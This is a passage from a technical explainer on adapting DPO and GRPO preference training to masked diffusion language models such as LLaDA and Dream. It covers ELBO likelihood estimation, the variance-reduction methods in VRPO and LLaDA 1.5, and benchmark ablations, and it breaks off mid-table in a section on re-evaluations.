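# Adapting DPO and reinforcement-learning preference objectives to diffusion language models

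## How masked diffusion models generate text, and why their likelihoods are hard to compute

Most widely used language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends only on the text before it. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order and often several at a time. The name comes from image generators, which start from noise and gradually remove it; in text, the masks serve as the noise. Speed is a large part of the appeal. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*, a survey by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), reports speeds of about 1,000 tokens per second for two commercial systems, Inception Labs' Mercury and Google's Gemini Diffusion, roughly ten times the speed of autoregressive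 counterparts.

Once a language model has learned to predict text and to follow instructions, developers usually train it further on judgements of its answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to one prompt, with one of the two marked as better. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The inventors of both methods had autoregressive models in mind, and both methods rest on the log-probability of a complete answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, an autoregressive model with weights $\theta$ gives it as a plain sum:

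$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

One forward pass (a single run of the network over the text) yields all $L$ terms. A masked diffusion model also defines a probability for every answer, but computing it exactly is infeasible for answers of any realistic length.

### Masking and unmasking

Masked diffusion training hides tokens in a text and teaches a network to predict them. It draws a masking level $t$ between 0 and 1, then masks each token independently with probability $t$, so the text is intact at $t=0$ and fully masked at $t=1$. The network takes the masked text as input and outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position at once.

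Generation runs the other way. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the steps for their model LLaDA:

1. Place the prompt in front of a row of masks. The user chooses the length of the row and the number of steps.
2. Predict a token for every masked position.
3. Keep some of the predictions and put masks back over the rest. In a step from level $t$ down to level $s$, a fraction $s/t$ of the predictions goes back under the mask on average.
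4. Repeat until no masks remain.

With eight positions and four steps, for example, the network first predicts all eight tokens and keeps two. It then predicts the other six with those two as context, keeps two more, and repeats until all eight are filled. In this kind of diffusion, a kept token never changes. Tokens kept in the same step are predicted from the same input, without conditioning on one another. Using fewer steps therefore makes generation faster but the text cruder.

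In theory, the choice of which predictions to keep is random, but in practice Nie and colleagues often keep those to which the network assigns the highest probability, a rule they call low-confidence remasking. They also sometimes divide the answer into blocks and finish each block before starting the next. The sequence of partly masked texts that leads to an answer is called its unmasking path, or its trajectory in many papers. Many paths can lead to the same answer, which causes much of the difficulty in computing likelihoods.

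Like nearly all current language models, masked diffusion models are transformers. The main structural change in LLaDA is the removal of the causal mask, which keeps each position in an autoregressive transformer from drawing on later ones. An autoregressive model factors the probability of a text into one prediction per token in a fixed order, while a masked diffusion model has predictions for any subset of tokens given any other. An autoregressive model can also store its intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them (KV caching). The standard form of caching does not work in LLaDA because, without the causal mask, every newly filled position can alter the computation at every other position.

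### LLaDA, Dream and block diffusion

Much of the early work on preference training for diffusion language models started from LLaDA 8B or Dream 7B. Nie and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of instructions and responses, masking only the response. LLaDA's base model scored 70.7 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, against 53.1 for Meta's LLaMA3 8B. It was level or behind on many other tests, and Nie and colleagues suspect that differences in training data explain both the strengths and the weaknesses. They listed the lack of reinforcement learning among the model's limitations.

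Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) built Dream 7B by copying the configuration and weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, then continuing training with the masking objective on 580 billion tokens. An autoregressive network uses its internal state at one position to predict the token at the next, and Dream keeps that offset so that the inherited weights stay useful. Dream's base model scored 77.2 on GSM8K, against 70.9 for LLaDA in the same evaluation. Ye and colleagues point out that Dream used about a quarter of LLaDA's training data, but that count leaves out the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5.

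After fine-tuning on 1.8 million instruction pairs, Dream scored 81.0 on GSM8K and 39.2 on the harder MATH benchmark. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 91.6 and 75.5. The gap shows how much room was left for further training, though it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the two models differ in many other ways.

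LLaDA and Dream are now dated. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, which has better average scores than either. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters.

Block diffusion is a compromise between the two ways of writing. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, cut the text into $B$ blocks, generate the blocks from left to right, and fill each one by diffusion:

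$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p_\theta(y^{b}\mid x,\,y^{<b})$$

Here $y^b$ is the text of block $b$ and $y^{<b}$ is everything before it. Finished blocks no longer change, so caching works again, and the answer can be of any length. But *Set Diffusion* (2026) notes that each block must be complete before the next can begin, which limits parallel generation and prevents the model from filling gaps at arbitrary positions. LLaDA can also decode block by block, but only as a way of sampling from a network that learned to use the whole text in both directions. Block diffusion instead builds the left-to-right order of the blocks into the training objective and the network's attention pattern.

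### The training loss and the likelihood bound

LLaDA's training loss is the ordinary prediction error on the masked tokens with one extra weight. For instruction data it reads

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_t)\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the answer after masking at level $t$, $M$ is the set of positions that ended up masked, and the average runs over training examples, masking levels and mask patterns. Pre-training uses the same formula without a prompt.

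The weight $1/t$ corrects for the number of masked tokens. A 100-token answer has about 10 masked positions at $t=0.1$ and about 90 at $t=0.9$. Multiplying the first sum by 10 and the second by 1.11 puts both on the scale of the full 100 tokens. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) gives this interpretation. Ye and colleagues describe the same weight as placing more importance on nearly clean text, which is also right. Fewer tokens are masked at low $t$, so each one counts for more.

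With the sign reversed, and for one fixed answer, the same expression is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, write it as a double average:

$$\mathcal B_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{t}\;\mathbb E_{y_t\mid t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_t)\right]\;\le\;\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The outer average is over masking levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the inner average is over the mask patterns possible at each level.

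Nie and colleagues point to an equivalence between masked diffusion models and models that write in every possible order, which explains why the ELBO is a lower bound. For any order of revealing the tokens, the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens at each step. The ELBO is the average of the logarithm of this product over all orders. For a model that reveals tokens one at a time in random order, the true log-likelihood is the logarithm of the average product. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the two are equal only when every order gives the same probability.

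Neither number is practical to compute exactly. An answer of $L$ tokens has $2^L-1$ mask patterns with at least one mask, and each pattern needs its own forward pass, so a 20-token answer needs more than a million passes. Instead, one estimates the ELBO by sampling some masking levels, drawing one or more patterns at each, and averaging the results.

The number of draws needed depends on the form of the sum. Nie and colleagues found that the version above needed over 1,000 draws before the estimate settled, while an equivalent version needed only 128. The second version picks the number of masked tokens, $l$, uniformly from 1 to $L$, then masks exactly that many and uses the weight $L/l$. It still takes 128 forward passes to estimate a likelihood that an autoregressive model computes in one, and training also requires backpropagating through each draw.

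### A two-token example

Suppose the answer is "A B". With both positions masked, the network gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. It gives B a probability of 0.9 once A is in place, and A a probability of 0.8 once B is in place.

Revealing A first gives $0.5\times0.9=0.45$, and revealing B first gives $0.5\times0.8=0.40$. If the order is random, the likelihood of the answer is the average of the two, 0.425, and its logarithm is −0.856. The ELBO is the average of the two logarithms, −0.799 and −0.916, which is −0.857, so the bound is almost exact here. Zhu and colleagues also treat the gap as negligible for a well-trained model.

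Estimating the bound from a single draw is another matter. At half masking ($t=0.5$, weight 2) there are four equally likely outcomes:

| Masked positions | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 × (ln 0.5 + ln 0.5) | −2.77 |
| A only | 2 × ln 0.8 | −0.45 |
| B only | 2 × ln 0.9 | −0.21 |
| Neither | no terms | 0 |

Their average is −0.857, as it should be, but no single draw is close to it. Two independent draws for the same answer, with the network unchanged, can differ by 2.77, a factor of 16 in probability. The masking level adds more noise. The average over patterns is −0.43 at $t=0.1$ and −1.28 at $t=0.9$, and only the average over all levels gives the ELBO.

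Low masking levels also produce rare extreme values. At $t=0.01$, a draw leaves both tokens visible 98% of the time and returns 0, but a draw that hides only B returns $100\times\ln 0.9=-10.5$. Fixing the number of masked tokens in advance removes both the draws that mask nothing and the extreme values. For this answer, it gives −1.39 half the time and −0.45 or −0.21 otherwise.

This kind of noise also hurts ordinary training. Arriola and colleagues tested block diffusion with blocks of a single token, where its objective equals the autoregressive one on average. On a standard text collection, their autoregressive model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 22.88, while the block diffusion model reached 25.56. The difference came from random masking, which hides half the tokens on average and so leaves half as many to learn from in each batch. When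 they masked every token instead, the variance of the loss fell from 1.52 to 0.11 and the perplexity matched the autoregressive model's. With larger blocks, masking every token no longer makes the two objectives equal, and the likelihood bound becomes looser.

The likelihood also depends on how the model decodes, and taking more draws does not remove this dependence. The figure of 0.425 assumes a random order. If the same network decodes from left to right, it always reveals A first and the likelihood of "A B" is 0.45. If it fills both positions in one step, the likelihood is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. A one-pass estimate, which many papers call mean-field, also gives 0.25 because it masks the whole answer, runs the network once and treats the tokens as independent.

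The likelihood depends on both the network and the decoding procedure. If the network's predictions were consistent with one another, revealing one token at a time would give the same product of probabilities in any order, but nothing in the architecture enforces this. The ELBO describes random-order decoding, whereas people who use LLaDA mostly decode by confidence or in blocks. Even a perfect estimate of the ELBO would therefore describe a slightly different distribution from the one that produced the answer.

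### Where DPO needs log-probabilities

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposes a shorter replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a reward model to human comparisons and then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly under it. DPO optimizes the same objective with a single loss computed directly on the comparisons.

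The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The second ingredient is the training goal. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ the same for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The goal is to maximise

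$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

This goal has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model according to reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

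with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this back turns the goal into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

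$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum and fits it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

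where $h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)$ is the amount by which training has raised or lowered the log-probability of an answer.

This last step adds an assumption, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats DPO's equivalence to RLHF as conditional. For diffusion models, it matters more that the derivation never uses left-to-right order, so $\pi(y\mid x)$ can be any probability distribution over whole answers, including one defined by a masked diffusion model.

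The order in which a model generates tokens matters only when computing the loss, which contains the log-probabilities of the better and worse answers under both the model in training and the reference model. Each gradient step raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, with a weight that grows the worse the model currently ranks the pair. This weight depends on all four log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model's output degenerate, so an adaptation cannot simply drop it. An autoregressive model requires four forward passes to compute the four log-probabilities. With a diffusion model, each becomes a noisy average like the one in the example. VRPO, the version of DPO used to train LLaDA 1.5, is designed to control that noise.

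### Where GRPO needs log-probabilities

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a model for mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second large network to predict how much reward to expect, as a baseline for judging each answer. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of a group of answers. For each prompt, a recent copy of the model, $\pi_{\rm old}$, writes $G$ answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$ with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of an answer is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

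$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and the rest −0.58 each. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{k=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,k}\,A_i,\ \rho^{\rm clip}_{i,k}\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}\big)$$

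where $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ and

$$\rho_{i,k}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,k}\mid x,\,o_{i,<k})}{\pi_{\rm old}(o_{i,k}\mid x,\,o_{i,<k})}$$

compares the current and the old probability of token $k$. The clipped ratio $\rho^{\rm clip}_{i,k}$ equals $\rho_{i,k}$ inside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearer end of that range outside it. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. For a good answer, the incentive to raise a token's probability ends once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$. For a bad one, the incentive to lower it ends below $1-\varepsilon$.

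The advantages depend only on rewards, not on log-probabilities. Computing the ratios $\rho_{i,k}$ requires log-probabilities from the current and old models. The KL term requires them from the current and reference models, because *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model.

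Updating only once per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, does not avoid the problem. The ratio then equals 1 and clipping has no effect, but the gradient of the ratio is still the gradient of a log-probability. The clipping range also gives a sense of how much error is tolerable. It is normally narrow, from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, while in the two-token example sampling noise alone could change a whole-answer ratio by a factor of 16.

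The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes GRPO with a single ratio per answer, $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)/\pi_{\rm old}(o_i\mid x)$, instead of one per token. For an autoregressive model, this is a design choice, because the whole-answer ratio is the product of the token ratios. For a masked diffusion model, neither is readily available. The whole-answer ratio requires the likelihoods that nobody can compute exactly. The token ratio conditions each token on everything to its left and nothing to its right, and a diffusion model that filled in the answer in another order never made that prediction. One could mask everything to the right and compute the ratio anyway, using one forward pass per token, but the result would reflect the likelihood under left-to-right decoding (0.45 in the example), whatever order the model used. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues,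 2026) accordingly describes the estimation of token scores, policy and loss as the part of reinforcement learning that researchers must rethink for diffusion language models.

### Five things that might carry over

Yu and colleagues write that much of the data and infrastructure built for autoregressive models has moved, or could move, to diffusion models. For preference training that claim is too coarse to test, because "the method" bundles together several things that can move separately. *DeepSeekMath* already splits training methods into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm. For diffusion models it helps to divide the algorithm again, and to count the network's weights as well:

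- Preference data are prompts with pairs of answers and a mark for the better one. They are plain text and contain no probabilities, so any language model can read them.
- A reward function takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a score. It may be a trained model or a verifiable reward, meaning a rule such as a check of the final number or a unit test for code.
- The preference objective is the abstract goal, such as the DPO loss above with $\pi(y\mid x)$ left unspecified. GRPO's group comparison is an objective in the same sense.
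- The likelihood estimator is the procedure that supplies a number for $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ during training. In an autoregressive model it is exact and costs one forward pass, so papers on those models rarely treat it as a separate part.
- Trained weights are the parameter values of an existing network, like the Qwen2.5 weights from which Dream started.

Preference data reflect the model that wrote the answers, so Rafailov and colleagues recommend using that model as the reference. When it is unavailable, they first train a reference model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. Pairs written by an autoregressive model are off-policy for a diffusion model, which may seldom produce such answers itself. *DeepSeekMath* reports a related effect within a single autoregressive model. Fine-tuning on correct answers freshly sampled from the model during training clearly beat fine-tuning on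 those sampled once at the start. The advantage appeared mainly late in training, when the model had moved away from its starting point.

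## DPO with estimated likelihoods: VRPO and LLaDA 1.5

The simplest way to run DPO on a masked diffusion model is to keep the preference pairs and the objective and change only the likelihood estimator. Zhu and colleagues did this to train LLaDA 1.5 from LLaDA 8B Instruct. They replaced each log-probability in the DPO loss with an ELBO estimate, and they developed variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) to limit the effect of noise in those estimates.

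### A score made of four estimates

For one preference pair, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(s)$ with

$$s=\beta\big[\mathcal B_\theta(y_w)-\mathcal B_{\rm ref}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[\mathcal B_\theta(y_l)-\mathcal B_{\rm ref}(y_l)\big]$$

where $\mathcal B_\theta$ and $\mathcal B_{\rm ref}$ are the ELBOs under the model in training and the reference model. Zhu and colleagues call $s$ the preference score. It starts at zero, when the two models are identical, and grows as training comes to favour the better answer.

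Each ELBO is a lower bound, but the score is not a bound, because it adds two ELBOs and subtracts two. Training can therefore lower the ELBO of the worse answer without lowering that answer's likelihood. Zhu and colleagues treat the gap between ELBO and likelihood as negligible and still consider the substitution reliable. They expect the symmetric form of the DPO loss to reduce the effect of the gap further. For example, if an answer has about the same gap under both models, the gap largely cancels in the subtraction.

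The theory behind VRPO describes how far sampling noise pushes training away from the loss with exact ELBOs. It does not cover the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood, or the mismatch between random-order decoding and the decoding people use.

### Why unbiased noise biases the loss

Each of the four ELBOs is estimated by averaging over a few masked copies of the answer, so training uses an estimate $\hat s$ of the score $s$. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many draws. But the loss is a curved function of the score, so the effects of these errors on the loss do not average to zero.

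Suppose the true score is 0 and the estimate is +2 or −2 with equal probability, so it is correct on average. The loss at the true score is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.69$. The loss at the estimate is either $-\log\sigma(2)=0.13$ or $-\log\sigma(-2)=2.13$, which average 1.13. This average is higher than 0.69 because the underestimate raises the loss by more than the overestimate lowers it.

The noise also distorts the weight DPO gives to each pair's gradient, $\sigma(-s)$. A true score of 2 should give a weight of 0.12, but if noise turns that score into 0 or 4 with equal probability, the average weight is 0.26. For a true score of −2, noise of the same size lowers the average weight from 0.88 to 0.74. The noise therefore narrows the gap in weight between pairs the model still needs to learn and pairs it has already learned.

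For a batch of $m$ pairs, Zhu and colleagues split the error of the estimated loss into three parts:

- a bias, which comes from the curvature just described
- the variance due to which pairs happen to be in the batch, which any DPO training has
- the variance due to the random masks, which an autoregressive model does not have

Both variances shrink in proportion to $1/m$ as the batch grows, but the bias remains because it has the same sign for every pair. Larger batches alone therefore cannot correct for a noisy likelihood estimator.

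The main theorem ties both of the errors specific to diffusion models to the variance of the score estimate:

$$|\text{bias}|\le\mathbb E\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big],\qquad V_{\rm mask}\le 4\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big]$$

Here $V_{\rm mask}$ is the variance due to random masks for a single pair. The averages are over preference pairs, and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$ is the variance over masking levels and mask patterns for each pair. The proof works because $\log\sigma$ has a slope between 0 and 1, so an error in the score never causes a larger error in the loss.

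These bounds are loose. In the example above, the standard deviation is 2, so the theorem limits the bias to 2, while the actual bias is 0.43. Because the second derivative of $\log\sigma$ is never larger than 1/4 in size, the bias also has a tighter limit of an eighth of the variance, or 0.5 in the example. With either limit on the bias, reducing the variance of the score tightens the limits on both errors. Zhu and colleagues derive similar bounds for the gradient, and all three parts of VRPO aim to reduce the variance of the score.

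### More masked copies, each at its own level

The most direct remedy is to average over more masked copies. With $n$ independent copies, the variance of an ELBO estimate is proportional to $1/n$ and the computation to $n$. Zhu and colleagues use $n=8$ by default. Each preference pair then takes 32 forward passes (eight copies of two answers under two models), compared with four for an autoregressive model.

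The copies can be divided in different ways. One could draw a few masking levels and try several mask patterns at each, or draw a new level for every copy. Let $\mu(t)$ be the average estimate at masking level $t$, and $v(t)$ the variance among the patterns at that level. With $n_t$ levels and $n_y$ patterns per level, the variance of the ELBO estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal B})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[\mu(t)]}{n_t}+\frac{\mathbb E_t[v(t)]}{n_t\,n_y}$$

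The product $n_t n_y$ is the total number of copies, so when that total is fixed, the second term is the same for any choice of $n_t$ and $n_y$. The first term is smallest when every copy has its own level. VRPO therefore draws one mask pattern per level, without extra computation.

The two-token answer "A B" shows how much this can matter. In the version of the ELBO that fixes the number of masked tokens in advance, masking both tokens gives an estimate of −1.39, and masking one gives −0.33 on average. The choice between one and two masks contributes a variance of 0.280, and the choice of which single token to mask adds only 0.007. Averaging four masked copies, each with a separately drawn number of masks, reduces the variance from 0.287 for a single copy to 0.072. If all four copies share one drawn number of masks, the variance is still 0.281.

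*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports, from measurements on a full-sized model, that most of the variance in ELBO estimates comes from the random masking level rather than from which tokens are masked at that level.

### The same masks for the model and its reference

The last part of VRPO gives the model in training and the reference model the same masked copies of each answer, so draws that make one model's estimate unusually high or low tend to do the same to the other's.

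Suppose a reference model gives B a probability of 0.8 once A is in place, and A a probability of 0.7 once B is in place. The model in training gives them 0.9 and 0.8, as before, and both models give each token 0.5 when both positions are masked. At half masking, the four equally likely mask patterns lead to these estimates:

| Masked positions | Model in training | Reference model | Difference |
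|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −2.77 | −2.77 | 0 |
| A only | −0.45 | −0.71 | 0.27 |
| B only | −0.21 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference averages 0.13 whether the two models share masks or use independent ones. With shared masks, it stays between 0 and 0.27. With independent masks, one model may receive the fully masked copy while the other receives the intact one, so the difference ranges from −2.77 to 2.77. Its variance is then about 150 times as large, and the noise is much larger than the improvement that DPO needs to measure.

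In general, the variance of the difference for one answer is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta-\hat{\mathcal B}_{\rm ref})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal B}_{\rm ref})-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta,\hat{\mathcal B}_{\rm ref})$$

The covariance is zero with independent masks and positive with shared masks, as long as masked copies that are harder for one model to predict also tend to be harder for the other. Zhu and colleagues consider this a natural assumption because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference. Before the first update, the two models are identical, so every shared draw gives a difference of exactly zero. As training moves the model away from its reference, less of the noise cancels. VRPO does not share masks between the better and worse answers, so the noise from the two answers still adds up.

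Zhu and colleagues call this technique antithetic sampling, but it is usually called common random numbers. Antithetic sampling ordinarily means averaging negatively correlated draws so that their errors tend to cancel. This technique estimates a difference, whose variance falls when the two terms are positively correlated. The name has caused some confusion. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopts the technique and the name, and attributes the benefit to negative correlation. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) also adopts the technique and correctly describes the covariance as positive.

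*Cord* (2026) uses the technique's standard name in a related problem, comparing the rewards of different decoding settings on one prompt. It proves that independent random draws add exactly $2\,\mathrm{Var}_u[m(u)]$ to the variance of the comparison, a term that sharing the draw removes. Here $m(u)$ is the average reward for a random draw $u$.

The technique works for any objective that subtracts two ELBOs of the same answer, not only DPO. Zhu and colleagues point to the KL term in GRPO as another place to use it.

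### Training and reported results

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct for one epoch on 350,000 preference pairs from an internal collection. Using eight masked copies took about eight times as much compute as using one, but they estimate that the run used less than 0.5% of the compute for pre-training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | LLaDA Instruct | LLaDA 1.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
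| GSM8K | grade-school math | 78.6 | 83.3 | 4.7 |
| MATH | competition math | 42.2 | 42.6 | 0.4 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 33.3 | 36.9 | 3.6 |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | 49.4 | 52.4 | 3.0 |
| MBPP | short Python programs | 41.0 | 42.8 | 1.8 |
| IFEval | instructions that a program can check | 62.2 | 66.2 | 4.0 |
| Arena-Hard | difficult user requests, graded by a language model | 10.0 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
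| AlignBench | Chinese-language requests, graded out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| MTBench | two-turn conversations, graded out of 10 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

Every score went up, but by different amounts. The model solved five more of the 164 HumanEval problems, while the gains on MATH and MTBench were close to zero. Zhu and colleagues tried several decoding strategies and used the best one for each task, so the scores depend on the decoding strategy as well as the training.

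### What each part of VRPO contributes

To separate the three parts, Zhu and colleagues started from a base setting with four masked copies, each at its own masking level, and with shared masks. They then changed the number of copies, the way the copies were divided among levels, or the sharing. All columns except the last use shared masks:

| | 1 copy | 4 copies (base) | 8 copies | 2 levels, 2 masks each | 1 level, 4 masks | 4 copies, separate masks |
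|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the score | 44.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 2,183.7 |
| Variance of the loss | 0.087 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 | 0.0073 | 0.032 | 62.0 |
| Variance of the gradient | 13.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 41.7 | 42.3 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| GPQA | 34.3 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 34.9 | 35.9 |
| HumanEval | 50.6 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 47.0 |
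| MBPP | 40.6 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 41.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 |
| IFEval | 63.9 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 13.5 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| AlignBench | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| MTBench | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

The variances of the loss and gradient count only the part that comes from random masking.

Using more copies helped, with diminishing returns. Going from one copy to four raised the GSM8K score by 2.7 points, and going from four to eight added another 0.5. The variance of the estimated preference score roughly halved between four copies and eight, as the theory predicts. Between one copy and four, it fell by a factor of twenty, but the theory predicts a factor of four for a fixed pair of models, so something else must have contributed. The models from the separate training runs may have moved different distances from the reference,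 or a few extreme draws may have dominated the measurement.

In the single-copy column, DPO used a rough estimate but still raised the Arena-Hard score from 10.0 before training to 13.5, which is most of the full gain. On GSM8K it gained only 1.5 of the full 4.7 points, and scores on MATH, MBPP and MTBench fell slightly.

The evidence for drawing a new masking level for each copy is the most consistent. With the same amount of computation, four masking levels with one mask each beat one level with four masks on all nine benchmarks, though some differences are tiny, such as 0.1 points on Arena-Hard.

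### A thousandfold rise in variance with little effect

Using separate masks raised the variance of the score from 2.2 to 2,183.7, but GSM8K fell only from 82.8 to 82.0, and Arena-Hard rose from 13.9 to 15.6, the highest value in the table. Five other benchmarks fell, AlignBench stayed the same and MATH rose by 0.1. The clearest loss was on HumanEval, which dropped from 51.2 to 47.0, below the model's score of 49.4 before preference training.

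Zhu and colleagues find this understandable because VRPO makes optimization more accurate by reducing errors in the loss and its gradient, but benchmark scores also depend on how well the model generalizes and on many other factors. They also suggest that separate masks may expose the model to a broader range of data patterns, which could help on some tasks.

The second suggestion seems to conflict with how the method works. The reference model is frozen, so only the model in training learns from the masked copies. With four copies per answer, that model receives four randomly masked versions whether or not the masks are shared. Sharing the masks only determines whether the reference model receives the same four versions.

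The gradient offers a more direct explanation. Its variance rose only from 2.5 to 10.6, and training follows the gradient, not the value of the loss. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\sigma(-\hat s)\,\nabla_\theta\hat s$$

The reference model's estimates do not depend on $\theta$, so they affect this expression only through the weight $\sigma(-\hat s)$, which lies between 0 and 1. An error of 40 in the score can add as much as 40 to the loss, but it changes the weight by less than 1. Separate masks therefore make the weighting of the pairs much more random without making the updates arbitrarily large.

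The benchmark results fit this account fairly well. Using a single copy with shared masks instead of four copies with separate masks reduces the variance of the score from 2,183.7 to 44.0, but it raises the variance of the gradient from 10.6 to 13.0 and lowers GSM8K accuracy from 82.0 to 80.1. Across the six settings, the variance of the gradient predicts GSM8K accuracy better than the variance of the score does, although it does not predict the order perfectly.

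Chance may account for some of the rest. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so 0.8 points is about ten questions. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a difference of 1.7 points is also within ordinary sampling error.

With separate masks, DPO still improved on the original model on seven of the nine benchmarks, tied it on MTBench and scored lower only on HumanEval. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that VRPO's techniques are necessary for effective preference optimization is therefore too strong for shared masks. Sharing masks is still worth doing because it adds no computation and seems to help on most tasks.

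### Re-evaluations by other groups

The headline gain on GSM8K looks smaller in an evaluation from Meta. In *dTRPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA Instruct and LLaDA 1.5 under a single protocol as baselines for their method, and also applied VRPO to another base model. They used harder versions of the two programming benchmarks, with additional tests, and added LiveCodeBench, which has more difficult programming problems.

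| Benchmark | LLaDA Instruct | LLaDA 1.5 | Gain | Gain in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.47 | 79.45 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
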